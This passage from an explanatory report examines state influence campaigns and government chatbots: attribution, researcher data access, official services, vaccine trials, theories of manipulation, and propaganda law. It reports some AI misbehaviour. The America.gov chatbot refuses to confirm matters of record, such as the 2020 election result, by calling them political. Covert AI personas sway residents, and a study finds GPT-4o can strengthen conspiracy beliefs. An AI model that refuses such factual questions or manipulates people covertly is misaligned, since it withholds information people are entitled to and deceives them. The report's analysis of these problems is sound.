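Social media platforms can see the email addresses and internet connections behind an account, and the account's activity in private groups. Model companies see prompts and drafts, including those that nobody posts. Outside researchers see public posts, website registrations and material that sources give them. Intelligence services can intercept messages and recruit informants, but often don't publish what they find, to protect their sources.

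Investigators with legal powers can trace a campaign much further. US court documents link the Meliorator bot farm to an editor at RT and an officer of Russia's security service, a connection no outsider could have established from the 968 accounts alone. But the agencies that hold these powers have their own political interests. Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken* quotes a 2022 study by Pamment and Smith, who argue that holders of secret evidence need capable open-source researchers if they want their findings to seem objective.

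A company may also be attributing a campaign against itself, as OpenAI was in its report on Chinese campaigns about AI. It connected the accounts behind the tariff cartoons with others that falsely claimed hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of the accounts making that claim had posted text from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI linked the two groups by their public behaviour. The accounts reposted one another, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within hours. X had apparently suspended them independently, which is some corroboration. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026), independent researchers thought the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference over data centres was thin.

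A model company can't see what people do with open-weight models they run on their own computers. If the Chinese police user had polished the Takaichi report with a local copy of DeepSeek, OpenAI would have had no hashtag to search for. The posts would still have been public, but so few people saw them that researchers probably wouldn't have noticed them either. Platforms could still compare login records, and investigators could still follow money or receive leaks.

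### Getting data from the platforms

Outside researchers now see less of social media than they did in 2022. X withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X's packages for large users reportedly started at $42,000 a month in 2023, more than many university projects have for a year. Many detection studies depend on the archives Twitter published of posts from state operations it had removed. Twitter stopped publishing them after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, so researchers have no comparable collection from the years when language models became common.

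The EU has tried to reverse this by law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks", including risks to elections. It covers public data, such as posts anyone can read, and data that only the company holds, which researchers need a national regulator's approval to get.

The Commission's first fine under the act, of €120 million, went to X in December 2025 for breaches including obstructing access to public data. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that X had delayed reviews, set tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting posts with software (scraping). According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, platforms also may not use prices to restrict research or reject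 people because they have no university post. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to comply, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine.

Access still depends heavily on the company. X rejected about three quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to trackers described on Snurblog, the media scholar Axel Bruns's blog.

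Nobody had obtained non-public data under the EU's Digital Services Act by the autumn of 2026. Applications opened on 28 October 2025, and one team applied for TikTok data that day. The Irish regulator rejected the request about 80 working days later on five of seven criteria, according to the team's account, *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026). For example, the team had not proved that its members qualified as researchers, or shown clearly enough that they had no commercial interests. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reported from a conference talk that regulators had approved none.

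Even a working system would rarely suit investigations like the Takaichi case. Researchers must apply separately for each platform, show that their subject poses a risk to the EU, and meet security standards designed for sensitive data. Studying a campaign on X, YouTube and Pixiv would take two applications, and Pixiv isn't covered. Harm to a Japanese politician's reputation would also be hard to present as a risk to the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, so researchers may eventually be able to ask OpenAI for data too.

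A British taskforce, in a report led by Boutopoulou, recommends combining scraping, data donated by users, and an independent body that would hold platforms' data. Scraping would show what Marta posted, and donated data would show which residents saw it. Only the independent body might hold the login records showing who was typing, and Britain hasn't created it yet.

### Fewer investigators in Washington

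The United States has closed or cut most of the government offices that worked on foreign influence campaigns. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024 after Congress did not renew it, and the department abolished a smaller successor in April 2025. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared warnings with social media companies. That August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject.

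Officials defended the closures partly by arguing that such offices had helped suppress Americans' lawful speech. That concern deserves an answer, because a government office that reports accounts to platforms can mistake a sincere citizen for a foreign agent, and detectors make that mistake often. But the closures also removed people who could combine secret intelligence with company records. The FBI helped write the 2024 advisory that explained how Meliorator worked, and companies and universities don't have the legal powers behind such work. In Europe, VIGINUM and the EEAS still publish findings, though they focus mainly on campaigns from abroad.

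### After exposure

Platforms usually respond to a traced campaign by removing its accounts. The Chinese police user reported that platforms had quickly taken down many of the anti-Takaichi accounts, but other accounts were posting the same memes with the improved hashtag three weeks later. Spamouflage has also continued after Meta's attribution in 2023 and OpenAI's disclosures in 2024. Losing an account does little harm to its operator unless the account had built up genuine followers, so removal probably hurts patient campaigns more than careless ones.

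Publicity can also do harm. Smith and colleagues note that acting against an obscure campaign may draw attention to it, and they expect organisations connected with Russia to challenge attributions in court. A wrong accusation could ruin a sincere activist, so investigators have reason to publish evidence that others can check.

Sanctions can cut off money and legal distribution, but operators find ways around them. More than 85% of the traffic to RT and Sputnik's replacement sites came from EU countries, where the originals were banned. In September 2025 researchers linked Rybar, which was under sanctions, to a new outlet called REST Media. A month earlier, a user linked to Rybar had given ChatGPT one of the outlet's articles and asked for comments on it, three of which appeared on Telegram.

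Indictments rarely lead to a trial when the accused live in the country that employed them. In April 2023, the United States charged 34 Chinese police officers, who are safe from arrest as long as they stay in China. The case was more useful as a public record of their methods, which investigators could compare with the ChatGPT user's prompts two years later.

Governments use sanctions and indictments mainly against foreigners. If the dam ministry deceives its own citizens, the country's police are unlikely to investigate, and a foreign government has little reason to. Residents would then depend on platforms based abroad, journalists, leakers and whatever independence the courts have. South Korea's courts were independent enough that in 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a four-year prison sentence for Won Sei-hoon, who had led the intelligence service during the 2012 election campaign.

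## Where does a public information service become manipulation?

Nearly all the campaigns described so far hid their sponsor. Governments also run conversational agents under their own names, and most of these do useful, routine work such as explaining tax rules. Others can mislead people even though the government's role is disclosed.

### What official chatbots do

GOV.UK Chat answers questions in the British government's phone app, drawing on some 80,000 pages of official guidance. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions between its quiet start on 26 March 2026 and its official launch on 14 May, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. Those people made up a little over 1% of the app's 563,000 registered users (Civil Service World, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). In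 August the team that builds it still called it experimental (*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026).

The GOV.UK Chat team has published more about accuracy than most. According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the share of accurate answers rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools mark the answers, and many of the answers they fail are incomplete rather than false. The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope, so about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer.

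An answer counts as accurate here if it matches the government's published guidance. That guidance is the best authority on a tax deadline, but on a disputed policy it may give only one side's account. If the dam ministry's web pages left out the engineers' doubts about the valley's geology, a chatbot that reproduced those pages perfectly would score 100% for accuracy.

Ukraine's Diia.AI also carries out tasks. It issues residency certificates, notifies people of traffic fines and sends them a payment link, according to *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), published by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. The ministry, which described the service in May as an open beta test, says Google's platform guarantees accurate answers but gives no measurement of their accuracy. Ferchuk (2026) writes in *Створюємо технологічне майбутнє під час війни*, a column on the ministry's work, that the agent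 has helped 3.7 million citizens, but this figure doesn't show how often it was right. Singapore began testing a chatbot in August 2026. SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)* warns users that the chatbot cannot decide whether they are eligible for anything.

Some services have simply given bad answers. New York City's chatbot for business owners told them they could take a cut of their employees' tips, which is illegal, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. The city added disclaimers and improved some answers, but took the service down only in early February 2026, more than two years after its launch (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). Malaysia shut down a government chatbot for giving nonsensical answers. When it returned almost a year later, it still made mistakes (Wong, *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong*, 2026).

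### The America.gov refusals

The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026, using Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Its first answers contradicted President Trump on several subjects. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reports that the chatbot told Associated Press reporters that official sources did not show widespread fraud changing the result of the 2020 election. While Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the chatbot began to decline such questions, calling them political. It also declined to say whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

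The next day the answers varied from user to user. Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* getting a refusal at about 9:15 a.m., while the chatbot told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. By late afternoon Lotz was getting the original answers again. The chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

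Nobody outside the government knows why this happened. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that when a question is close to what a model treats as too political, chance can determine whether the model answers or refuses. The two models may also handle such questions differently, and the site reuses some stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could explain it, but said the chatbot's instructions could also be steering it towards the views of the president's party. The refusals began during the launch event, which makes a deliberate change plausible. But the answers returned a day later, which fits chance at least as well, unless someone reversed the change.

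Whatever the cause, the refusals treated matters of record as opinion. Federal documents record who won the electoral vote in 2020, but the chatbot called the subject "political commentary". A user who saw only the refusal learned nothing false, but could not tell whether an official, a company or a random choice of words had caused it.

### Health chatbots in trials

Health agencies have a stronger reason than most to want a persuasive chatbot, and researchers have tested several on vaccination. In *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines attitudes and intentions*, Altay, Hacquin and colleagues (2021) gave some of 701 French participants a scripted chatbot that answered common questions about the vaccines. Using it for a few minutes improved people's attitudes toward the vaccines and, to a smaller degree, their intention to get vaccinated.

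Later trials gave mixed results. In *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance in Thailand, Hong Kong, and Singapore*, Lee, Dabak and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 2,045 people who had put off vaccinating themselves or their children to use a chatbot or not. After a week, chatbot use seemed to protect confidence in the vaccine among Thai parents. In Hong Kong, 26% of parents who used a chatbot had become less willing to vaccinate their child, compared with 12% of the other parents. The trial made many comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to assume that a health chatbot will help.

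*Conversations with AI chatbots increase short-term vaccine intentions but do not outperform standard public health messaging* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about the HPV vaccine, which prevents cervical cancer. Three minutes with a chatbot raised their intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points out of 100 compared with no message. Reading official health material raised it at least as much, and that effect lasted 45 days, while the chatbots' effect had faded by day 15.

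*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake among middle school girls* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that measured behaviour among 2,671 parents in China. After two weeks, 7.1% of parents with access to a chatbot had got their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of those without. The comparison group received no leaflet, so the two trials are compatible. A health ministry that wants to use chatbot conversations, and the personal details people reveal in them, should at least show that they work better than a leaflet.

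### What makes influence manipulative

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the account that fits Marta most closely. It defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion openly gives someone reasons, and coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, so in both cases the person knows what is happening. A manipulated person doesn't, and so can't allow for the influence. The farmer might discount a ministry's opinion of its own dam, but has no reason to discount a neighbour's. On this account, manipulation harms the farmer's ability to reach his own decision, even if he would have reached the same one anyway.

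Hiddenness alone seems both too broad and too narrow a test for manipulation. Lines painted closer together before a bend make drivers slow down without noticing, and few people object. Someone can also manipulate openly, for example by telling a relative that missing a family dinner will break their grandmother's heart. Susser and colleagues can answer the first example by saying that road markings serve the driver's own aim of staying alive. The second is harder for them to answer, unless influence counts as hidden whenever the target fails to notice how it works.

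Deception is a simpler criterion. A speaker deceives by giving false facts or a false identity, and Marta gives a false identity even when every figure she posts about the dam is correct. But a chatbot that carries the ministry's crest and makes only true statements does neither, however much it leaves out. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) offers a wider criterion, under which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulator thinks they should be. This would cover officials who know the geology matters but instruct the chatbot to keep residents' attention on jobs, because they are trying to give residents a picture that they themselves consider incomplete.

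Other accounts focus on vulnerability. Susser and colleagues include it in their definition of online manipulation, which targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Exploiting a worry can be hard to distinguish from answering it. Suppose a parent tells a vaccination chatbot that she fears the HPV vaccine causes infertility. Giving her the evidence on fertility responds to her reason for hesitating. If the agency has a record of her recent miscarriage and the chatbot uses it to frighten her about cancer, it is exploiting a fact that makes her easier to sway but has no bearing on whether the vaccine is safe.

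*(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (Klenk, 2022) argues that manipulation need not be hidden, and that manipulators want an effect and don't care whether their method helps the other person see the reasons for it. By this account, a ministry manipulates the public if it tests fifty versions of a message and keeps whichever one moves opinion most. Even if the winning version is true, the ministry would have chosen a misleading one just as readily.

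### The objection that all public communication persuades

Governments have long tried to change people's minds. Anti-smoking campaigns use photographs of diseased lungs, road safety films show grieving parents, and finance ministers present budgets in a flattering order. No description of a dam is neutral either, because the writer must choose whether to begin with the electricity or the flooded farms. If choosing facts for their effect counts as manipulation, every government does it all the time, and the term can't be used to identify practices worth preventing.

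The objection defeats any test that requires neutrality, but it is weaker against the accounts above because they all allow persuasion. An anti-smoking advertisement carries the health department's name, its claims are true, and the fear it arouses is roughly in proportion to the danger. A smoker can see what the department wants and decide whether to listen. The advertisement would lose something that makes it acceptable if the department removed its name, invented a patient, or showed it only to people who had just lost a parent to cancer. Many cases will lie between these, but persuasion and manipulation are still different even if the change from one to the other is gradual.

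A defender of the ministry could add that voters elected the government to build the dam, so explaining and defending it is part of the job. This seems right so long as the government speaks in its own name. But being elected doesn't justify trying to control what voters believe about the government's record, because an election gives a mandate only if voters formed their judgement of the government with some independence from it. A government that doesn't hold free elections can't use this argument, and neither can one addressing another country's voters.

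The objection is weaker for a chatbot in one respect. Everyone can see a poster, so the farmers' association can answer it in public. But a chatbot may give each resident a different argument, and nobody outside the ministry sees them all. Critics can answer these arguments only if the ministry publishes the chatbot's instructions or lets outsiders test it.

### Six tests

These accounts suggest six questions, each of which someone outside the government could at least partly check.

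1. Does the reader know who is speaking? The label has to identify the government as well as the machine, and has to appear where the conversation takes place.
2. Are the claims accurate, and can the reader look up the source? GOV.UK Chat does well here, because its answers link to the guidance.
3. Does the service give facts that are unfavourable to the government? This needs a comparison with something other than the government's own pages, such as an auditor's report or a court judgment.
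4. Does the service serve the public, or the survival of the government? Nearly every good service does a little of both, since a benefits chatbot that works may win votes. One way to check is to ask whether the answers would have to change if the opposition won the next election. Payment dates would stay the same, while praise for the president would not.
5. Does the service use personal data to find people's weak points? Looking up a claimant's income to calculate a payment is different from looking up who is lonely or in debt in order to choose an argument.
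6. Can people contest an answer, or go elsewhere? Britain has promised that helplines will stay open, in *Millions to get faster easier access to government support* (2026), and Singapore's officials say their chatbot does not replace helplines or staff, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

Official accuracy figures don't cover the third test, but auditors can measure it. Suppose they list 20 important facts about the dam from engineering reports and court files, ten that favour the ministry and ten that don't, and ask the chatbot neutral questions to which each fact is relevant. If it mentions nine of the favourable facts and two of the unfavourable ones, the gap is probably not an accident, since one at least that large would occur by chance in only about one in 180 audits. All 11 facts could still be accurate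 and well sourced. Someone independent has to write the list, because a ministry writing its own would leave out the same facts as its chatbot.

Singapore has tried to make some of this information routine. MLex's *Singapore issues transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026) describes a voluntary "info card" that tells users about a chatbot's limits and use of data, and where to complain. The card would help with the last two tests, but a list of general limits might not mention an instruction to avoid the subject of protests.

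Failing a test doesn't always mean manipulation. New York's chatbot failed the second test badly, but its errors came from poor engineering and served nobody's interests. Hiding the speaker is more serious than most other failures because it keeps readers from applying the remaining tests. A resident who doesn't know that the ministry runs Marta has no reason to ask what Marta leaves out, and can't complain to anybody about it.

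### Five cases

| | Benefits chatbot | Vaccination bot that tailors its arguments | Declared ministry bot that defends a disputed policy | Hidden personas telling the truth | Hidden personas spreading falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker disclosed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Accurate and sourced | Mostly | Yes, if it cites the trials | Possibly | The facts are, the life story isn't | No |
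| Unfavourable facts | Yes, if it explains how to appeal | Yes, if it mentions side effects | Often missing | Possibly | No |
| Aim | Helping claimants | Public health | The policy, and the government's standing | Varies | Usually the government's advantage |
| Personal data | To work out a payment | Safe if limited to worries the user raises | Seldom needed | May guide whom to approach | May guide whom to approach |
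| Contest or leave | Yes, if staff and appeals remain | Yes, if clinics still see people who refuse | Depends on a free press | No | No |
| Judgement | Information | Acceptable persuasion, within these limits | Advocacy, or manipulation if it poses as neutral | Manipulation | Manipulation, with further harm |

The benefits chatbot is the easy case, but it could still mislead people in ways that are hard to notice. An office under pressure to save money might instruct it to answer questions about one payment without mentioning another the claimant could get. Each answer would be correct, but the claimant would be worse off for having trusted it.

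Tailoring alone doesn't make the vaccination bot manipulative, since a good nurse also responds to a parent's particular worries. The limits in the table matter more because the experiments on personal data suggest that having a file on someone makes a conversation only slightly more persuasive. A health agency that used only what the parent chose to say would therefore lose almost none of the bot's persuasiveness.

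Whether a ministry's openly declared chatbot is manipulative depends partly on the country. Residents can treat a one-sided official chatbot like a press office if newspapers can report engineers' doubts about the dam, but the same chatbot may be their only source if the government has closed those newspapers. The way the chatbot is presented also matters. Putting it on a page titled "The case for the dam" makes its purpose plain, while offering it as a place to ask anything about government services encourages people to assume its answers are complete.

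Covert official messaging has serious defenders when the information is true, and the best case for it is that it might save lives. Suppose a rumour is keeping people from a safe vaccine, and they distrust the health ministry so much that they reject anything it publishes. Two hundred invented personas, posing as neighbours and giving accurate figures, might persuade some of them to get vaccinated.

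However, the personas still give residents false information about who believes what. People reasonably count a neighbour's opinion as separate evidence, but here two hundred of those opinions came from one office. Exposure would also do lasting damage. People who distrusted the ministry would learn that they were right, and might begin to suspect real neighbours who say the vaccine is safe, as Chinese internet users came to suspect any praise of their government. Doctors, priests or local nurses who agree with the message could pass it on under their own names, and if the ministry can't find any, it should perhaps find out why.

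### State agents that answer disinformation

The hardest cases are those where the state is responding to someone else's deception. Suppose a neighbouring country uses personas to tell the valley's residents that the dam stands on a fault and will collapse. The ministry could run openly labelled agents that find residents who repeat the story and try to change their minds.

There is good evidence that conversations with AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then rebutted that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. The rebuttals lowered belief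 by about 20% on average, so a person who started at 80 would typically end at about 64.

The reduction was the same size two months later, whereas most of the effect of chatbot conversations about political issues was gone within a month. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The effect may have lasted because participants learned specific facts about something they cared about, though people who believe a theory may also have more room to change their views than people with an opinion on taxes.

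Researchers ran these conversations, so the experiments didn't test how people respond to a government's chatbot. Someone who thinks officials are hiding the truth about the dam has an obvious reason to distrust one. The participants also named the theories themselves, whereas a ministry would choose which beliefs to correct. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o could strengthen conspiracy beliefs about as well as it weakened them. Instructing it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to strengthen them, which is a reason to require accuracy from any state agent.

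Schroeder and colleagues recommend many defences in their paper on AI swarms, but they consider defensive agents perhaps the most dangerous. They warn that in a government's hands, these agents "could suppress dissent or amplify incumbents". They also observe that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, so the people deciding what to correct may have the most to gain from a bad decision. In the dam example, this could happen without anyone planning it. The ministry's own engineers have doubts about the geology. An agent instructed to rebut "false claims about dam safety" would be arguing against a story that is exaggerated but not baseless, and with residents who had read the engineers' report.

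Schroeder and colleagues would accept defensive agents only under strict conditions. An independent body should oversee the agents, the public should be able to inspect the criteria for calling something a manipulative campaign, and every message should clearly state its source. The agents should act only after someone has detected and verified manipulation, and they should act sparingly, because a flood of official replies would drown out real people as effectively as the campaign did.

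Without verification, an agent that replied to every flagged account could end up mostly correcting ordinary citizens. In the earlier example of a platform with a million accounts, over nine in ten of the accounts that the detector flagged were genuine. Even a verified campaign can spread a true claim, so the criteria need separate findings on who is behind the accounts and whether the claim is false. If the neighbouring country's personas were right about the geology, the ministry could still expose them, but the honest reply about the dam would be to publish the engineers' report.

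The conditions partly conflict. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest using labelled messages to prepare communities for a campaign in advance, when there is no campaign yet to verify. Warning people about common tricks, such as invented experts, avoids most of this problem because it takes no side on the dam. Warning them about a specific claim is harder to justify, because it lets the ministry call an argument disinformation before anyone has made it.

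Readers must be able to see the mark, so a statistical watermark is not enough. Independent oversight is the hardest condition to meet, because the governments most likely to misuse conversational agents are also the most likely to control the oversight body.

In a more modest design, the agent would wait for people to contact it. A resident who had heard the collapse story could ask an official chatbot about it and get the evidence, including the engineers' doubts, with links to documents the ministry didn't write. Nobody would have to decide which citizens needed correcting, and the government would have no list of people who had repeated the wrong story. The service would reach far fewer people, and would probably miss the firmest believers, who have the least reason to consult a ministry.

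## What do laws forbid governments to do?

If the farmer proved that the ministry runs Marta, the legality would depend first on which country the ministry belongs to and whether Marta's readers live there. Laws on government communication mostly protect a government's own citizens, and several regulate matters such as public spending or the treatment of rival parties rather than deception.

### The American ban on paying for propaganda

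Since 1951 the US Congress has barred federal agencies from spending public money on propaganda. The current ban, in a spending law for the 2026 fiscal year, covers "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" that Congress has not authorised, and extends to private contractors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, has interpreted these words case by case. Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026), an advocacy group's explainer, lists three kinds of communication that GAO treats as illegal: purely partisan material, material that glorifies an agency or official, and covert material that seems to come from someone independent of the government.

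GAO tests for covert material by asking whether the agency hid its role from the message's intended audience. GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015) applied this test to a social media campaign. To build support for a rule on which streams and wetlands federal law protects, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used Thunderclap, a service that posted one message from many people's accounts at the same moment. The EPA wrote the message in an ordinary person's voice, including the words "I support EPA's efforts to protect it for my health, my family". On 29 September 2014 the message appeared on 980 accounts, with about 1.8 million followers and friends in total.

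The 980 supporters knew that the EPA had written the message, because the sign-up page carried its name and logo. GAO decided that the supporters were only passing the message on to its intended audience, their followers, to whom it looked like a friend's own words. The message mentioned the EPA, but as a cause the friend supported rather than as the author.

The EPA objected that supporters could edit the message, chose to post it and weren't paid. GAO replied that a supporter's agreement doesn't change who wrote the words.

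| What the agency did | GAO's finding |
|---|---|
| Small business agency wrote editorials for newspapers to print (1986) | Covert propaganda, since editors knew the source but readers did not |
| Medicare agency sent television stations ready-made news reports (2004) | Covert propaganda, for the same reason |
| Education department paid for favourable commentary on a schools law (2005) | Covert propaganda, although the commentator sincerely supported the law |
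| Defense Department gave talking points to retired officers who worked as media analysts (2009) | Allowed, since it did not engage them to deliver its message |
| Health department's contractor published opinions on health policy (2010) | Allowed, since the articles were not part of the contract |
| EPA offered the public ready-made tweets ending in its account name (2015) | Allowed, since readers could see the source |

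In its formal reply, the EPA (2016) argued that its case was no worse than the Defense Department's, which had cost millions of dollars. The argument has some merit, because television viewers probably knew no more about the officers' talking points than Twitter users knew about Thunderclap. GAO distinguishes between supplying the message itself and supplying only information that might shape it, so an agency that briefs sympathetic people and lets them choose their words is legally much safer than one that writes for them.

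If the dam ministry were an American agency, Marta would easily fail the test for covert propaganda, because none of her readers can tell who writes her comments. She would fail even though her figures were accurate and a contractor ran the account. The ministry's declared chatbot would pass, even if it left out the engineers' doubts. GAO gives agencies wide discretion to defend their policies, but it could object if the chatbot's answers were purely partisan or mostly praised the ministry.

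The words "within the United States" exclude foreign audiences. A separate statute on covert action bars secret operations intended to influence American politics or public opinion, but it too protects only Americans. Neither rule would have stopped the US military from posing as Filipinos to discredit Chinese vaccines.

### A ban without much enforcement

An agency that spends money on something Congress has forbidden also breaks the Antideficiency Act, a law against spending money that Congress has not provided. Officials who do this knowingly and wilfully face up to two years in prison. But GAO can only report its findings, not punish anyone. In September 2016 the EPA answered that it had broken no law and would not discipline anyone.

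A more openly political case followed nine years later. Axios' *Trump's Housing Department posts rare partisan shutdown alert* (2025) reports that a banner on the department's website read "The Radical Left are going to shut down the government". Common Cause (2025), a campaign group, asked GAO to investigate, arguing that the banner gave no neutral information about housing and served only to disparage a party. The complaint relied on the ban on partisan material because the banner's source was clear.

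Other departments also blamed Democrats for the shutdown, some of them in furloughed employees' out-of-office emails. *Watchdog won’t discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), which enforces the Hatch Act's limits on partisan activity by federal employees, declined to discipline the agencies but warned against "derogatory" messages. The same office had acted against individual employees. *OSC Highlights Recent Hatch Act Enforcement Actions* (U.S. Office of Special Counsel, 2026) describes three settlements, one with an employee who promoted a presidential candidate to a patient during a mental health test.

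GAO was also reviewing a partisan video that the Department of Homeland Security made during a lapse in funding. In March 2026, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked GAO to review a second video as well. GAO does not seem to have published a decision on either.

GAO's position has weakened too. Pasachoff, Glass and colleagues (2026) found in *GAO data reveal the decline of ordinary appropriations law* that agencies once often asked GAO for rulings before spending money, but none had done so in the second Trump administration. Members of Congress now ask for rulings only against presidents of the other party. The House Appropriations Committee has voted two years in a row to cut GAO's budget significantly. GAO still rules against administrations of both parties, but agencies have less reason to fear a ruling they expect their own side to dismiss.

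### Germany's rule before elections

Germany's limit comes from its constitution, and courts enforce it. The Christian Democrats, then in opposition, complained about publicity that the federal government had paid for before the 1976 election. *Staatliche Mittel im Wahlkampf* (2019), a paper by the German parliament's research service, explains the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling of 2 March 1977 on the complaint.

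The court started from the principle that all state authority comes from the people. Political opinion should therefore form among citizens and pass from them to the state. A government that uses public money to help its own parties reverses this, and may keep itself in power by doing so. It also denies other parties their right to compete on equal terms.

The court accepted that governments need to explain their plans and decisions. German Federal Government's *Right to information* cites the same ruling in support of the government's press work. The difficulty was to say where information ends and election advertising begins, and the court gave several signs:

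- The material's promotional style clearly outweighs its information.
- Government advertisements and brochures pile up before an election without any need of the public's to justify them.
- Shortly before the vote, the government publishes reports of its achievements in large numbers and at considerable expense, even if they are sober and factual.

Shortly before an election, the government must stop nearly all publicity. The court did not fix exactly when this period starts, but suggested the day the federal president sets the election date, usually about six months ahead. The government may still publish neutral information that an urgent event makes necessary. For example, the ministry could warn the valley about a flood the week before polling day, but it could not send every household a booklet on the dam's benefits.

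This scheme is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot publishes only when somebody asks. If 100,000 voters ask the ministry's chatbot about jobs in the month before an election, and each gets a list of the government's successes, the ministry has in effect distributed 100,000 achievement reports, though every reader requested one. A court would probably object if it looked at the effect, but might not if it looked at who started each conversation.

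The neutrality duty now extends well beyond election advertising. Hufen (2026), in *Rechtsprechung und Literatur zum Thema „Neutralitätsgebot“ bzw. Chancengleichheit der Parteien*, lists the case law, starting with the 1977 ruling. Ministers may campaign as party politicians, but not with their office's authority or resources. In one case, the education minister, Johanna Wanka, used a press release with the ministry's logo and the federal eagle to call for a "red card" for the far-right party AfD. The Federal Constitutional Court (2018) held that neutrality applies outside election campaigns too, and that a government may answer criticism factually but has no right to retaliate.

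Angela Merkel lost a similar case. In *Statement by Federal Chancellor Merkel on the election of the Minister-President* (2022), the Federal Constitutional Court held that a statement she made as chancellor in Pretoria in February 2020, and its publication on government websites, had violated the AfD's right to equal opportunities. The judgment came 28 months after the statement, when Merkel had already left office. Still, a German party can get a binding ruling against the head of government, whereas an American party must rely on the agency to respect GAO's opinion.

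The 1977 ruling forbids the government to advertise, openly or secretly, for parties and other groups that take part in forming political opinion. Using Marta would probably break this rule if the parties disagreed about the dam. Paying a firm to run her would hardly change that, since the court was concerned with how the government used public resources. But the rule protects competition between German parties, so it would not cover a German campaign aimed at another country's voters.

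### British propriety rules

Britain relies more on professional standards. The Civil Service Code requires honesty and impartiality, and the propriety guidance for government communicators says their work should be objective, explanatory and not party political. These rules apply to contractors only through the department that hires them.

The Government Communication Service's policy on generative AI commits staff not to create misleading content, and not to use the technology to communicate with the public without human oversight. This probably means overseeing the system as a whole, because a strict reading would require a person to check each message, which is impractical for a conversational agent.

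These rules haven't always kept the government's role visible. In 2019 Middle East Eye reported that a contractor for the Home Office's counter-terrorism programme had created a Facebook page called This Is Woke, which presented itself as a media outlet for young Muslims. Outside enforcement exists mainly for advertising. Also in 2019, the Advertising Standards Authority found that the Department for Work and Pensions had made misleading claims in advertisements for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit.

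A stricter law applies to referendums. For the last 28 days before a vote, ministers, departments and publicly funded bodies may not publish material on the question. However, the law, which Parliament passed in 2000, exempts material supplied in response to specific requests for information. A departmental chatbot that only answers questions might therefore be able to argue for one side until polling day, while the department could not send out a leaflet.

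### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems used by public authorities as well as companies, and it covers suppliers and users outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. Article 5 bans manipulative systems. To show that Marta breaks this ban, a regulator would have to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
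2. It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. It thereby causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to somebody, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

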